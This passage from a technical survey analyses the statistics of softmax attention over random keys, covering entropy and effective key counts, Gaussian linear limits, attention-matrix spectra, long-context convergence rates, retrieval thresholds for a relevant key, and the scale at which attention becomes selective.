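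The next term of the expansion adds (δ_j² − v)/2 inside the bracket, where v is the mean squared deviation in the row. To the same order, the entropy of the row, −Σ w_j log w_j with natural logarithms, is log n − v/2. Entropy is log n for uniform weights and 0 when one key has all the weight. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* uses v as a diagnostic for trained heads by averaging it over a batch of inputs and taking the absolute value of the logarithm. A head with v near 1 scores near 0, and plain cosines at d = 64, with v = 1/64, score 4.2.

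The expansion also describes the output. If v_j now stands for the value vector of key j and v̄ for the average value, the output is

Σ w_j v_j ≈ v̄ + (1/n) Σ (s_j − s̄) v_j

The first term is the same for every query, and the second is the covariance between the scores and the values within the row. For example, if the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the plain average is (0.667, 0.667) and the covariance term is (0, −0.033). Their sum, (0.667, 0.633), is within 0.002 of the exact output. The covariance term is linear in the query because the scores are, so softmax attention with small scores is approximately a plain average plus a linear map of the query, whatever the distribution of the keys.

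### Normaliser, entropy and effective number of keys

At τ = 1 many scores are too large for the expansion, but a long row of Gaussian scores needs no expansion. Suppose the n scores are independent draws from N(0, τ²). By the law of large numbers, the average of exp(s_j) approaches its expected value, exp(τ²/2), so the softmax denominator settles at

Z ≈ n exp(τ²/2)

The entropy also requires the average score under the attention weights. Multiplying the density of N(0, τ²) by exp(s) and completing the square gives exp(τ²/2) times the density of N(τ², τ²). Softmax therefore shifts the distribution of the scores up by τ² and leaves its width unchanged. Since log w_j = s_j − log Z, the entropy is log Z minus the weighted average score:

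entropy ≈ log n + τ²/2 − τ² = log n − τ²/2

The effective number of keys is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. The sum of exp(2s_j) is about n exp(2τ²), and dividing it by Z² = n² exp(τ²) gives exp(τ²)/n, so

effective number ≈ n exp(−τ²)

For 1,000 keys in 64 dimensions, with cosines multiplied by κ, the formulas give the values below. The largest weight is calculated by assuming a top score of 3.24τ, the average maximum of 1,000 normal draws.

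| n = 1,000, d = 64 | Uniform weights | κ = 1 | κ = √d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score spread τ | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Normaliser | 1,000 | 1,008 | 1,649 |
| Entropy | 6.908 | 6.900 | 6.408 |
| Effective number of keys | 1,000 | 984 | 368 |
| Largest weight | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0155 |

With κ = 1, the highest-scoring key of a thousand gets about 1.5 times the uniform share of 1/n. With κ = √d, it gets about 15 times the uniform share, which is still under 2% of the total weight. In that case, about 16% of the keys have scores above τ² = 1, and together they get half of the weight.

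For unit vectors, the lighter tails of the cosines make the weights a little more even than in the Gaussian case. The effective number is n M(κ)²/M(2κ), where M is the exponential moment from the beta law. With n = 1,000, d = 64 and κ = 8, it is 387. Individual rows vary around these values. At τ = 1 and n = 1,000, chance variation among the keys moves the normaliser by about 4% and the effective number by about 19%. In a head with d_k = 64, the random length of the query also changes τ² by about 18% from row to row.

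The effective number depends on scores about 2τ standard deviations above the mean, because these dominate the sum of exp(2s_j). A row of 1,000 keys contains enough of them only when τ is below about 1.9. Giorlandino and Goldt note that the normaliser's fluctuations stop being Gaussian at this value of τ, which is half the value at which a few keys take most of the row's weight.

*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) gives the derivative of the entropy with respect to the scale κ as −κ times the variance of the cosines under the attention weights. For Gaussian scores, softmax shifts the distribution without changing its width, so this variance stays at 1/d. Integrating −κ/d from 0 to κ gives −κ²/(2d) = −τ²/2 again. The same paper places the transition to selective attention at κ ≈ √d, where τ reaches 1. That is too early for long rows, because a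 row of 1,000 keys has lost only 0.5 of its 6.9 nats of entropy at that scale.

### The linear limit for Gaussian keys

The covariance term is linear in the query only because the scores are small. With Gaussian keys, the output of a long row stays linear even when the scores are large. Take a single coordinate k drawn from N(0, 1) and let the score be uk. Then

exp(uk) exp(−k²/2) = exp(u²/2) exp(−(k−u)²/2)

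Weighting keys by exp(uk), known as exponential tilting, turns N(0, 1) into N(u, 1). In d dimensions, weighting by exp(u·k) turns N(m, Γ) into N(m + Γu, Γ). If the values are Vk for some matrix V, the output of an infinitely long row is V(m + Γu), which is affine in the query. In standard attention u = q/√d, so for standard Gaussian keys the weighted average key is q/√d. Its length is about 1, compared with about √d for an individual key.

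Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, credit this limit to Castin and colleagues and show why it is useful. In their setting, a prompt consists of pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, where the vector w changes from prompt to prompt, and the layer must predict y for a new x. The covariance between x and y is Σw, where Σ is the covariance of x. In the limit of a long prompt, an attention layer that applies Σ⁻¹ to the query and returns the y coordinate of the average therefore outputs exactly w·x. The output depends on w only through the covariance between x and y, which attention can estimate with almost uniform weights, without picking out any particular example.

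For finite prompts, Boursier and Boyer bound the mean squared distance between the output and its limit by a constant times log n divided by a power of n. They prove similar bounds for the gradients, which lets them extend results about training linear attention to softmax attention. In experiments with d = 5, the outputs and gradients of the two layers grew closer as the prompt got longer. Linear attention had lower error at every length tested, but the gap shrank with length. Softmax has no advantage on this task, and its uneven weights add noise at finite n.

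The exact linear limit depends on the keys being Gaussian. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, work out the limit for keys that fall into clusters with centres m₁, …, m_M, shares π₁, …, π_M and a common covariance Γ. With u as above, the average key becomes

Γu + Σ α_k m_k, where α_k is proportional to π_k exp(m_k·u)

The linear part remains, and a second softmax acts on whole clusters. For two equal clusters centred at m and −m, the extra term is m tanh(m·u). If m·u is 0.1, tanh(m·u) is 0.0997, so the term is practically linear. If m·u is 3, tanh(m·u) is 0.995, and nearly all the weight lies on one cluster.

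Gabet and colleagues show that this gate matters only for some tasks. The best rule for classifying points from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance is linear, and a single head can represent it. Removing noise from a point drawn from a mixture also requires a layer to infer the point's cluster. Two softmax heads do this optimally, but linear attention does not come close to the optimal error with any number of heads.

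### When the signal exceeds the noise

In a finite row, the attention output contains both the linear signal and noise from averaging random keys. For unit vectors with values equal to the keys, the signal is the output's component along the query. It equals the average cosine under the attention weights, which is about κ/d for κ well below d. The noise is the weighted sum of the parts of the keys perpendicular to the query. These parts have length close to 1 and random directions, so their weighted sum has length about √(Σ w_j²), or √(exp(τ²)/n).

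| d | κ | Signal κ/d | Noise at n = 1,000 | n at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 4,160 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.052 | 174 |
| 768 | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.032 | 591,000 |
| 768 | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 2,088 |

Since κ = τ√d, the signal is τ/√d, and the two lengths are equal when

n = d exp(τ²)/τ²

At a small scale the signal is too weak, and at a large scale the weight rests on too few keys to average out the noise. The number of keys n needed to reveal the query's direction in the output is smallest at τ = 1, the standard scale κ = √d, where it is 2.72d. For plain cosines it is about d², or 17 million keys at d = 4,096, which is more than any current context holds. These thresholds compare the signal with the total noise across all directions. The noise along a single direction is smaller by a factor of about √d, so a later layer that uses only one direction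 needs far fewer keys.

All queries share much of the noise. Two unrelated queries weight the same keys almost independently, so the inner product of their noise vectors is about 1/n, and each vector has squared length exp(τ²)/n. The cosine between the two vectors is therefore about exp(−τ²), which is 0.98 for κ = 1 at d = 64 and 0.37 for κ = √d. With plain cosines, nearly every token receives the same vector, the average of the keys.

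Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, prove an upper bound for this setting. Their tokens are independent random unit vectors, the scores are cosines or bilinear forms whose matrix has operator norm at most 1, and the value matrix has the same limit on its norm. If n log n is at least d and at most exp(√d), then with high probability every output has length at most

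C (√(log n / n) + (log n)/d)

for a constant C. Their proof splits the output into the plain average of the tokens, the linear term of the small-score expansion, and a remainder. The first part gives √(log n / n). The linear term has a mean of order 1/d, and the remainder accounts for (log n)/d, because the largest of n squared cosines is of that order.

The terms of this bound match the noise and signal for κ = 1 up to logarithms. The logarithm in the second term seems to come from the method of proof, which bounds the remainder for each key separately and adds the bounds. The leading part of the remainder is quadratic in the cosine and averages to zero because a key and its opposite have the same squared cosine. The typical length is then about 1/√n + 1/d. Karagodin and colleagues describe a token's first-layer step as being of order (log n)/d, but that term is the larger of the two in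 the bound only when n log n exceeds d², which for d = 512 requires more than about 26,000 tokens.

The bound can be used to compare transformer designs. Many transformers add the attention output to the token without rescaling it, so a short output barely moves the token. Two newer designs, Peri-LN and nGPT, first rescale the output to length 1. In the first layer, this moves a token further by a factor of at least order √(n/log n) or d/log n, whichever is smaller. For n = 1,000 and d = 512, that factor is about 12, ignoring constants. However, rescaling doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise. For the same n and d, the shared average is about 16 times as long as the signal, so in a layer with κ = 1 and random tokens, the larger step moves all tokens in nearly the same direction.

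### The singular values of the attention table

The similarity between rows also appears in the singular values of the full n × n table of weights. If every weight is 1/n, one singular value is 1 and all the others are 0. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, determine how far the table of a new head departs from this. They take Gaussian query and key weights and orthonormal tokens, so n is at most d, and let n, d and d_k grow in fixed proportion while τ stays constant. (In their notation τ is the inverse temperature β, because their scores have variance 1.)

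The normaliser of every row, divided by n, approaches exp(τ²/2), with an error of roughly order 1/√d for all rows at once, so one constant can replace the n different denominators. The largest singular value of the attention matrix tends to 1, and after subtracting the uniform matrix, almost all the others are of order d^(−1/2). Their size follows from the sum of squared weights in a row, which is exp(τ²)/n. The uniform part contributes 1/n to this sum, so the remaining singular values have a root-mean-square size of √((exp(τ²) − 1)/n). For n = 1,000 and τ = 1, that is 0.041.

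Their theorem also gives the shape of this bulk. Its singular values have the same limiting distribution as those of

(1/n) (τS + √(exp(τ²) − 1 − τ²) W)

where S is the table of scores scaled to variance 1, and W is a table of independent N(0,1) entries. The first term is the small-score expansion. The second represents the rest of the exponential function, which for the purposes of the spectrum behaves like fresh noise. The linear term accounts for 99% of the variance at τ = 0.125, 95% at τ = 0.31 (the initial spread of the smallest GPT-2 model) and 58% at τ = 1. The two terms are equal at τ ≈ 1.12.

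Nait Saada and colleagues had earlier replaced the attention table with one built from independent entries, whose squared singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard result for large matrices of this kind. The scores in S are not independent, because S is a product of two Gaussian matrices, and Hayase and colleagues prove that the true distribution extends further. If n = d = d_k = 1,000 and τ = 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives an upper edge of 0.083 for the bulk, while solving the equations for the sum above gives 0.095. For small τ, the true edge is 30% higher than the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The gap between the bulk and the top singular value is therefore narrower than the earlier model predicted, although at this size the top singular value is still ten times the edge of the bulk.

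Hayase and colleagues simulated ten draws at n = d = d_k = 1,000 and τ = 1. After they removed the top three squared singular values from each draw, the histogram of the rest was almost indistinguishable from that of the linear model. The second and third values lay outside the bulk, which the linear model doesn't reproduce and the theorem doesn't cover. They suspect that the curvature of the exponential is the cause. They also ran τ = 50, where each row puts practically all its weight on one key. Each squared singular value is then the number of queries that put their weight on a given key. These values matched a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which implies that about 37% of the keys receive no attention.

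### How quickly a long context settles

The law of large numbers guarantees that the output approaches its infinite-context limit for a fixed query and fixed weights. The speed depends on how many keys the query effectively uses. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, study the error as a function of n for a layer with fixed weights and independent tokens. They summarise the layer and the token distribution in one number, the attention horizon

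H = ‖Σ^(1/2) A Σ^(1/2)‖_op

where Σ is the covariance of the tokens and A is the score matrix including the division by √d_k. H is the largest score that two tokens can reach if each lies within one standard deviation of the mean, as measured by Σ. For standard Gaussian tokens it is the operator norm of A, while the score spread τ over all pairs is the Frobenius norm. Hence H = τ/√r, where r is the stable rank of the score matrix. At τ = 1, a head with the identity as its matrix in 64 dimensions has H = 1/8, and a rank-one head has H = 1.

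Bohbot and colleagues consider statistics that pool the outputs of all queries, such as their mean. For tokens with tails no heavier than Gaussian, they prove that the error is at most n^(−β) times a polynomial in √(log n), where β = 1/(2(1 + 32H²)). For the mean with Gaussian tokens, they improve the exponent to 1/(2(1 + H²)). They left open whether these exponents were sharp.

Yang (2026), in *Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts*, settles the Gaussian case. The expected error of any pooled statistic that changes no faster than the outputs themselves falls at least as fast as n^(−β), up to factors smaller than any power of n, with

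β = min(1/2, 1/(1 + H²))

and for every H some head attains this rate. The same exponent holds when each token can see only earlier ones.

| Exponent β of the error | H = 0.5 | H = 1 | H = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohbot and colleagues, general tokens | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Bohbot and colleagues, Gaussian mean | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Yang, Gaussian, sharp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With β = 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many tokens. With β = 0.2 it takes 32 times as many.

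The effective-number formula explains why H matters. A query x has score spread ‖Ax‖, so it uses about n exp(−‖Ax‖²) keys, and its squared error is about exp(‖Ax‖²)/n times the squared size of the values. Averaging over Gaussian queries gives a finite result only if H is below 1/√2, since otherwise rare long queries dominate the average. Below that threshold, Yang proves that n times the expected squared error of a single output converges to

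E[ exp(‖Ax‖²) (‖V‖_F² + ‖VAx‖²) ]

for a value matrix V. When A is the identity divided by √64, the average of exp(‖Ax‖²) is 2.76, close to the e that the effective-number formula gives for τ = 1. Above the threshold, the expected squared error of a single output falls more slowly than 1/n. At H = 1 it falls as n^(−0.62), and at H = 2 as n^(−0.21).

The exponent 1/(1 + H²) comes from a trade-off: queries with a larger spread have larger errors but are rarer. The share of queries with a spread of at least b√(2 log n) is about n^(−b²/H²), and for b between 1/2 and 1, the typical error at that spread is about n^(−(1−b)²). The product of the share and the error is largest at b = H²/(1 + H²), where it equals n^(−1/(1+H²)). For H = 2 and a million tokens, the queries that limit the accuracy have a spread of about 4.2, so they lie about 2.1 standard deviations out in the strongest direction.

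The proof and the measurements still disagree about how fast the error falls. In simulations with four-dimensional Gaussian tokens, Bohbot and colleagues fitted slopes that agreed well with 1/(2(1 + H²)). By Yang's theorem, the error must eventually fall faster than that, so the slopes must steepen at longer contexts. Fitting a power law over a limited range of n probably mixed the true exponent with slowly varying factors.

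Results on real text are qualitatively similar. Bohbot and colleagues measured convergence in the 12 layers of BigBird, a language model for long documents, on news and on Wikipedia text in three languages. The mean output converged more slowly than 1/√n, and more slowly still in layers with a larger H. They then fine-tuned the model to sort papers into 11 subject categories and replaced full attention with attention to a random sample of keys. With 1,101 sampled keys, a quarter of the total, accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for full attention. Doubling the sample added 0.7 points. The tokens of a text aren't independent Gaussian draws, so these results support the role of H but not any particular exponent.

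### When the score strength grows with the context

Yang also lets the scores grow with the context length n. The score matrix is H_n B, where B is a fixed matrix with operator norm 1 and H_n may increase with n. The natural scale for H_n is √(2 log n), which is about the largest of n standard normal draws. To isolate the noise, Yang gives each key a value that is independent of its score and has mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal output is then 0, so any nonzero output is error.

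The squared error of individual outputs tends to zero exactly when H_n grows more slowly than √(2 log n). If the ratio of the two tends to a constant c, the error tends to a positive limit. When c = 1, this limit is 0.094 for a rank-one B and 0.317 for a B with three equal singular values. In simulations with n = 1,024 tokens, the errors were 0.162 and 0.428, still well above these limits.

The linear law also fails at this strength. In any direction, a weighted average of keys can't reach farther than the farthest key, which for n Gaussian keys is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations out, or 3.7 for a thousand keys. Yang proves that the average grows in proportion to the query until it reaches this length and then stops growing, though its direction still follows the query.

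The error of the average over all outputs, unlike that of a single output, depends on whether different queries select the same keys. If ten queries each select one key, the noise in their values averages out when the keys are all different, but not when all ten select the same key. For independent values of variance 1, the expected squared error of the average is exactly the probability that two randomly chosen queries, each drawing one key according to its attention weights, draw the same key.

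In a rank-one head, the score is the product of one number from the query and one from the key. At very high strength, every query whose first number is positive selects the key with the largest second number, and every other query selects the key with the smallest. Two random queries then select the same key half the time, so the error tends to 1/2 however long the context is. When tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the extreme keys change as the text proceeds, and the limit is 1/4.

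Each additional direction in the score matrix spreads the queries' choices over more keys. With r directions of fixed strength, the error of the average falls as (log n)^(−(r−1)/2), even when each row puts its weight on a single key. In simulations with three equal directions and 2,048 tokens, where each query copied its highest-scoring key, the error was 0.057 when queries could attend to every key and 0.039 when they could attend only to earlier ones.

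A second direction whose singular value is a fraction ε of the first begins to matter only when log n is around 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, this requires log n ≈ 100, or about 10⁴³ tokens, so in practice such a head behaves like a rank-one head.

Yang tested one consequence in a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the noise of an average depends on the total attention each key receives over all queries, a system that stores values at reduced precision should protect the values with the largest totals. On a word-prediction test, ranking values by their squared average attention gave 0.17 percentage points fewer correct answers than ranking them by their average squared attention (95% interval −0.60 to 0.27). The distinction between these two quantities matters in the Gaussian model, but it made no detectable difference in this test.

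## How close a key must be to stand out

At the usual scales, softmax spreads its weight over a long row of random keys. If the row also contains one relevant key, whose cosine with the query is ρ, that key gets the most weight only if ρ is larger than every random key's cosine with the query. It gets more than half of the weight only if its exponentiated score exceeds the sum of the random keys' exponentiated scores.

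### The largest cosine in a row

The cosines of one query with n random keys are independent, and each exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−dε²/2). The expected number of keys above ε is therefore at most n exp(−dε²/2), which falls to 1 at

ε = √(2 log n / d)

The exact tail of the beta law has the same exponent when ε is small. So for ε slightly below this value, the expected number of keys with cosine above ε is large, and the chance that there are none is close to zero. The largest random cosine is therefore about √(2 log n / d) when log n is small compared with d.

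If d stays fixed while n grows, the largest cosine approaches 1. The density of the cosine t near 1 is proportional to (1−t)^((d−3)/2), so the chance that t exceeds 1 − δ is proportional to δ^((d−1)/2) for small δ. Setting this chance equal to 1/n gives the typical gap between the largest cosine and 1, which is of order n^(−2/(d−1)). In three dimensions, where the cosine is uniform, the closest of 1,000 random keys typically has a cosine of about 0.998 and lies within 4° of the query.

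One formula covers both cases. Apart from a slowly varying factor, the tail of the cosine is (1−ε²)^((d−1)/2), and this equals 1/n at

ε = √(1 − n^(−2/(d−1)))

Zhang (2015) proves in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* that the largest absolute cosine divided by this value tends to 1 as n grows, uniformly over all dimensions. If the query is a random direction independent of the keys, its largest cosine is unlikely to exceed this value by much, however the keys are arranged. When log n / d tends to a constant b, the formula tends to √(1 − e^(−2b)), so the largest cosine reaches 0.5 when n is about (4/3)^(d/2). That is about 10,000 keys at d = 64 and 10⁴⁸ at d = 768.

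Convergence to these limits is slow because they omit a factor in the tail probability that is far from 1. At d = 64, the exact chance of a cosine above 0.5 is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so it takes about 90,000 keys to expect one, rather than the 10,000 the limit gives. With 1,000 keys, the largest cosine has an exact median of 0.39 and falls between 0.34 and 0.46 in 90% of rows. The estimate √(2 log n / d) is 0.46, which only about 5% of rows exceed.

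### One query or all pairs

Many statements about random vectors concern the largest cosine over all pairs in a set. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) prove that for n random unit vectors, d times the square of this cosine is close to 4 log n − log log n, provided that log n grows no faster than √d, so the cosine is about √(4 log n / d). This is √2 times the largest cosine in one row because there are about n²/2 pairs, and the logarithm of n²/2 is about 2 log n.

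The cosines of different pairs aren't all independent, but Cai and colleagues show that the number of pairs with cosines above a high threshold nearly follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if the cosines were independent. In an earlier paper, *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, Cai and Jiang (2011) studied the largest absolute cosine, which matters in signal processing.

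The largest cosine over all pairs is about √2 times the largest in one row only when log n is small compared with d. If log n / d tends to b, the largest cosine over all pairs tends to √(1 − e^(−4b)), which is √(1 + e^(−2b)) times the value for one row. This ratio falls from √2 towards 1 as b grows. For 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, Cai and colleagues put the largest cosine between any two at about 0.62. Zhang's formula gives 0.49 for the largest cosine between one new random vector and those 50.

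### A relevant key among random ones

With a scale factor κ, the relevant key contributes exp(κρ) to the softmax denominator. The n random keys contribute about n exp(κ²/(2d)), from the normal approximation to the average of exp(κt). The relevant key therefore gets more than half of the weight when

κρ > log n + κ²/(2d)

If the left side exceeds the right by m, the key's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 73% for m = 1 and 95% for m = 3. Dividing by κ gives the smallest sufficient cosine at a given scale:

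ρ > (log n)/κ + κ/(2d)

The first term is large at small scales, where the number of random keys matters more than their scores. The second term grows with κ, because a larger scale also amplifies the highest scores among the random keys.

To find the best scale for a given ρ, maximise κρ − κ²/(2d) over κ. The maximum is at κ = ρd and equals dρ²/2, so some scale suffices when dρ²/2 > log n, or

ρ > √(2 log n / d)

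This is also the estimate of the largest random cosine. To see why, consider which random keys make up the sum. Softmax shifts the typical cosine of the weighted keys from 0 to κ/d. About n exp(−κ²/(2d)) keys have cosines near that value, and each contributes about exp(κ²/d), which together give the total n exp(κ²/(2d)). As κ grows, the sum comes from fewer keys with higher cosines. At κ = √(2d log n), the expected number of such keys falls to about 1, and their cosine κ/d is √(2 log n / d). By then the sum is essentially one exponential, that of the largest random cosine, so the relevant key wins if its own cosine is larger. (At the same scale, random keys begin to concentrate the weight even without a relevant key.)

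| d | n | Median largest random cosine | Best threshold √(2 log n / d) | κ for the best threshold | Threshold at κ = √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 30 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 38 | above 1 |
| 768 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 103 | 0.27 |
| 768 | 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 133 | 0.43 |

The standard scale κ = √d is far from the best one for long rows. In a 64-dimensional head at κ = 8, a key with a cosine of 0.5 holds half the weight against only 33 random keys. A key that points exactly along the query holds less than half once there are more than about 1,800. In 768 dimensions, at κ = √d, a key with a cosine of 0.5 holds half the weight against about 630,000 random keys. A head can lower the cosine a key needs to hold half the weight by learning longer queries or keys, which raises κ. At d = 768 and n = 100,000, a key with a cosine of 0.3 needs κ = 42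 to hold half the weight, about 1.5 times √d.

At the standard scale, the relevant key's share of the attention weight rises gradually as its cosine with the query increases. With d = 768 and n = 100,000, the key gets 10% of the weight at a cosine of 0.35 and 90% at 0.51.

Physicists have studied the same competition in associative memories, networks that store patterns and recover the stored pattern closest to a given cue. In recent versions, one update of the network is one step of softmax attention, with the cue as the query and the patterns as keys and values. Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, write the sum over the other patterns as the partition function of Derrida's random energy model, a standard model of many independent random energies. In the notation used here, their result for Gaussian patterns is that a cue recovers its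 pattern in one step if ρ exceeds

- (log n)/κ + κ/(2d), when κ is below √(2d log n);
- √(2 log n / d), when κ is above it.

The threshold therefore falls as κ increases and then stays constant. The formula based on the average sum incorrectly gives a threshold that rises again, reaching 0.61 at κ = 64 when d = 64 and n = 1,000. Beyond the transition, rare rows with an exceptionally large cosine raise the average far above the sum for a typical row.

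Lucibello and Mézard also treat the standard scaling, where κ grows like √d. A cue that matches its pattern exactly can then recover it from among about exp(√d) patterns, whereas the number is exponential in d when κ is proportional to d.

### Where the approximation is weakest

The thresholds at κ = √d are the most reliable of the figures above. For d = 64 and n = 1,000, the exact average of exp(κt) also gives a threshold of 0.93, and its sum varies little from row to row.

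The best thresholds are less accurate, especially at d = 64. At κ = 30, the normal approximation overstates the average of exp(κt) by a factor of 1.8. With the exact average, the best threshold is 0.44, at a scale of about 35, instead of 0.46. Even this is too high for a typical row. The key with the largest cosine in its row gets nearly all the weight once κ is large enough, and a key with a smaller cosine than some other key never gets more than half. The best threshold in any particular row is therefore exactly its largest random cosine, which has a median of 0.39. At d = 768 and n = 100,000, the best threshold is 0.173 with the normal approximation and 0.172 with the exact average, while the median largest random cosine is 0.156. In these examples, √(2 log n / d) overestimates the median by 11% to 20%.

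The normal tail fails when log n is comparable to d. It predicts that the largest random cosine reaches 1 at log n = d/2, but on a sphere the largest cosine at that point is √(1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.80, and it stays below 1 however many patterns there are. Petrova, Polyachenko and State (2026), in *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory*, use the normal tail and conclude that a memory with patterns on a sphere can hold at most about exp(d/2) of them. Lucibello and Mézard use the spherical tail and find no upper limit on the number of patterns, although log n / d grows only like half the logarithm of κ/d. The claimed limit is about 8 × 10¹³ keys at d = 64, far beyond any context length, but only 55 at d = 8.

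Gaussian patterns also vary in length. A typical one can be retrieved up to log n / d = 1/2, but Lucibello and Mézard guarantee retrieval of every pattern only up to (log 2)/4 ≈ 0.17. When there are exponentially many patterns, some are so short that they have a larger inner product with another pattern than with themselves.

Petrova and colleagues also consider replacing the exponential with a function that is practically zero below a cut-off. If the cut-off lies above the largest random cosine, the random patterns contribute almost nothing, and a pattern above the cut-off stands out without having to outweigh their sum. Softmax gives every key some weight, so a pattern always has to outweigh this sum to stand out.

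Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, measured the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in several language models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, with d = 768, the cosines have mean 0.27 and standard deviation 0.054, compared with 0 and 0.036 for random vectors. A cosine of 0.17, the best threshold for 100,000 random keys, would be below average among these embeddings. Luisto's measurements don't give the thresholds for actual attention heads, because they compare token vectors before any query or key matrix is applied.

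### A query that learns to find a weak signal

So far we have taken the cosine between the query and the relevant key as given. Barnfield and colleagues ask whether a query can learn the right direction from labelled examples. Each example is a sequence of n tokens in d dimensions. In a negative example, all tokens are standard Gaussian noise. In a positive example, θξ is added to R of the tokens, where ξ is a fixed unit vector and θ is the signal strength. The positions of these R tokens vary between examples. The model is an attention layer with a single query, followed by a linear classifier.

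Barnfield and colleagues first show that, with ideal parameters, attention classifies perfectly in the limit as n grows with R fixed, if θ exceeds √(2 log n) by any fixed factor greater than 1. The proof points the query along ξ and makes it very long, so that softmax selects the highest-scoring token. The highest score is about √(2 log n) in a negative example and about θ in a positive one, so a cut-off between these values separates the classes. This is the same condition as for a relevant key, because a token has length about √d. The cosine of an informative token with ξ is therefore about θ/√d, which exceeds √(2 log n / d) when θ exceeds √(2 log n).

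They compare attention with a classifier that averages all tokens equally and one that treats the whole sequence as a single long vector. Both of these classify perfectly only if θR/√n grows without limit. With one informative token among n = 1,000, √(2 log n) is 3.7 and √n is 32. At θ = 5 with equally common classes, the averaging classifier has an error of 47% by their formula, barely better than guessing. A classifier that thresholds the highest score, as in their proof, has an error of about 9%.

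Barnfield and colleagues also replace softmax with a fixed function that maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. This model again needs a signal of order √n, because about half of the noise tokens still get through. But the result depends on the function having no adjustable cut-off. A step function with a cut-off slightly above √(2 log n) would let the informative token through and block nearly all the noise. Softmax doesn't need a cut-off, because it compares each token with the others in its row.

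For training, they let d and the number of examples grow in proportion and keep n, R and θ fixed. All weights start at zero. The query's gradient depends on the classifier's weights, so the first gradient step leaves the query at zero but turns the classifier's weights partly towards ξ. The second step then aligns the query. Finally, they freeze the query and fit the classifier on new data. The absolute cosine between the query and ξ approaches 1 with an error proportional to d divided by the number of examples, and simulations with d = 1,000 match the predicted curve closely.

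The first step becomes harder for long sequences. According to their formulas, it gives the classifier's weights a cosine with ξ of

1/√(1 + n/(a(πθR)²))

where π is the share of positive examples and a is the number of examples per dimension. In their simulation with n = 10, R = 3, π = 0.2 and θ = 6, this is 0.75 for a = 1. With n = 1,000, R = 1, π = 0.5 and θ = 5, it is 0.08, and raising it to 0.71 takes 160 examples per dimension. So a long sequence that needs only a modest signal with ideal parameters can still need a lot of data under this training procedure.

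The trained attention classifier had a lower test error than both linear classifiers in simulations with n = 10, R = 1 and θ = 5. These simulations don't test the gap between the two signal requirements, because θ is above both √(2 log 10) = 2.1 and √10 = 3.2. Attention can do worse than the linear classifiers if the query is poorly aligned. With unsuitable learning rates, the query can point away from ξ, which lowers the scores of the informative tokens. For the logistic loss with positive examples in the minority, a large enough learning rate for the classifier's constant term prevents this once there are enough examples.

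Truong (2026), in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, studies the same kind of tokens without labels. The query has length 1, every sequence contains informative tokens, and training increases the expected squared length of the layer's output. Truong proves that with suitably decreasing step sizes the query converges to ξ or −ξ. The theorem covers a signal of bounded strength in a growing number of informative tokens, so it does not apply to a single weak token.

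Truong treats the sign as an unavoidable ambiguity, but a query at −ξ gives the informative tokens the lowest scores. One of the paper's lemmas states that the objective increases steadily as the query turns from −ξ to ξ, which would make −ξ unstable, but this is false for some of the parameters the lemma allows. In a very long sequence with 1% informative tokens, θ = 2 and an inverse temperature of 2, the squared length of the output is 3.999 at −ξ, 3.993 when the query's cosine with ξ is −0.25, and 7.35 at ξ. A query that starts close enough to −ξ therefore moves towards it during training and gives the informative tokens little weight.

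## How large the scale must be for attention to select

If the scale is large enough, softmax gives most of a row's weight to whichever random keys score highest, even when no key in the row is relevant. In diffuse attention, the weight spreads over more keys as the row gets longer. In selective attention, a few keys hold a fixed share of the weight however long the row is. In frozen attention, a single key holds practically all of it.

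The scale at which an attention row stops being diffuse depends on how many keys have scores close to the highest one. Published estimates of how this scale must grow with the number of keys n include √(log n), log n and powers of n. These estimates rest on different assumptions about the scores, but we can explain all of them by counting the keys with scores close to the highest.

### The random energy model

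Derrida introduced the random energy model in 1981 as a simple disordered system. Its N spins, each up or down, have 2^N configurations, and each configuration has an independent Gaussian energy. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). These probabilities are a softmax over n = 2^N Gaussian scores, so Giorlandino and Goldt treat each row of a newly initialised attention layer as one copy of the model.

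The softmax denominator of such a row behaves as it did for cosines. With n independent scores from N(0, τ²), most of it comes from keys with scores near τ², and the row contains about n exp(−τ²/2) of them. While this number is large, the denominator is a reliable average over many keys. It falls to 1 at

τ = √(2 log n)

Above this threshold strength, the average depends on scores higher than any in a typical row, and the sum in an actual row comes from its few highest scores. The threshold is 3.7 for a thousand keys, 4.8 for 100,000 and 5.3 for a million. In Yang's model, the error of a single output stops vanishing at the same strength.

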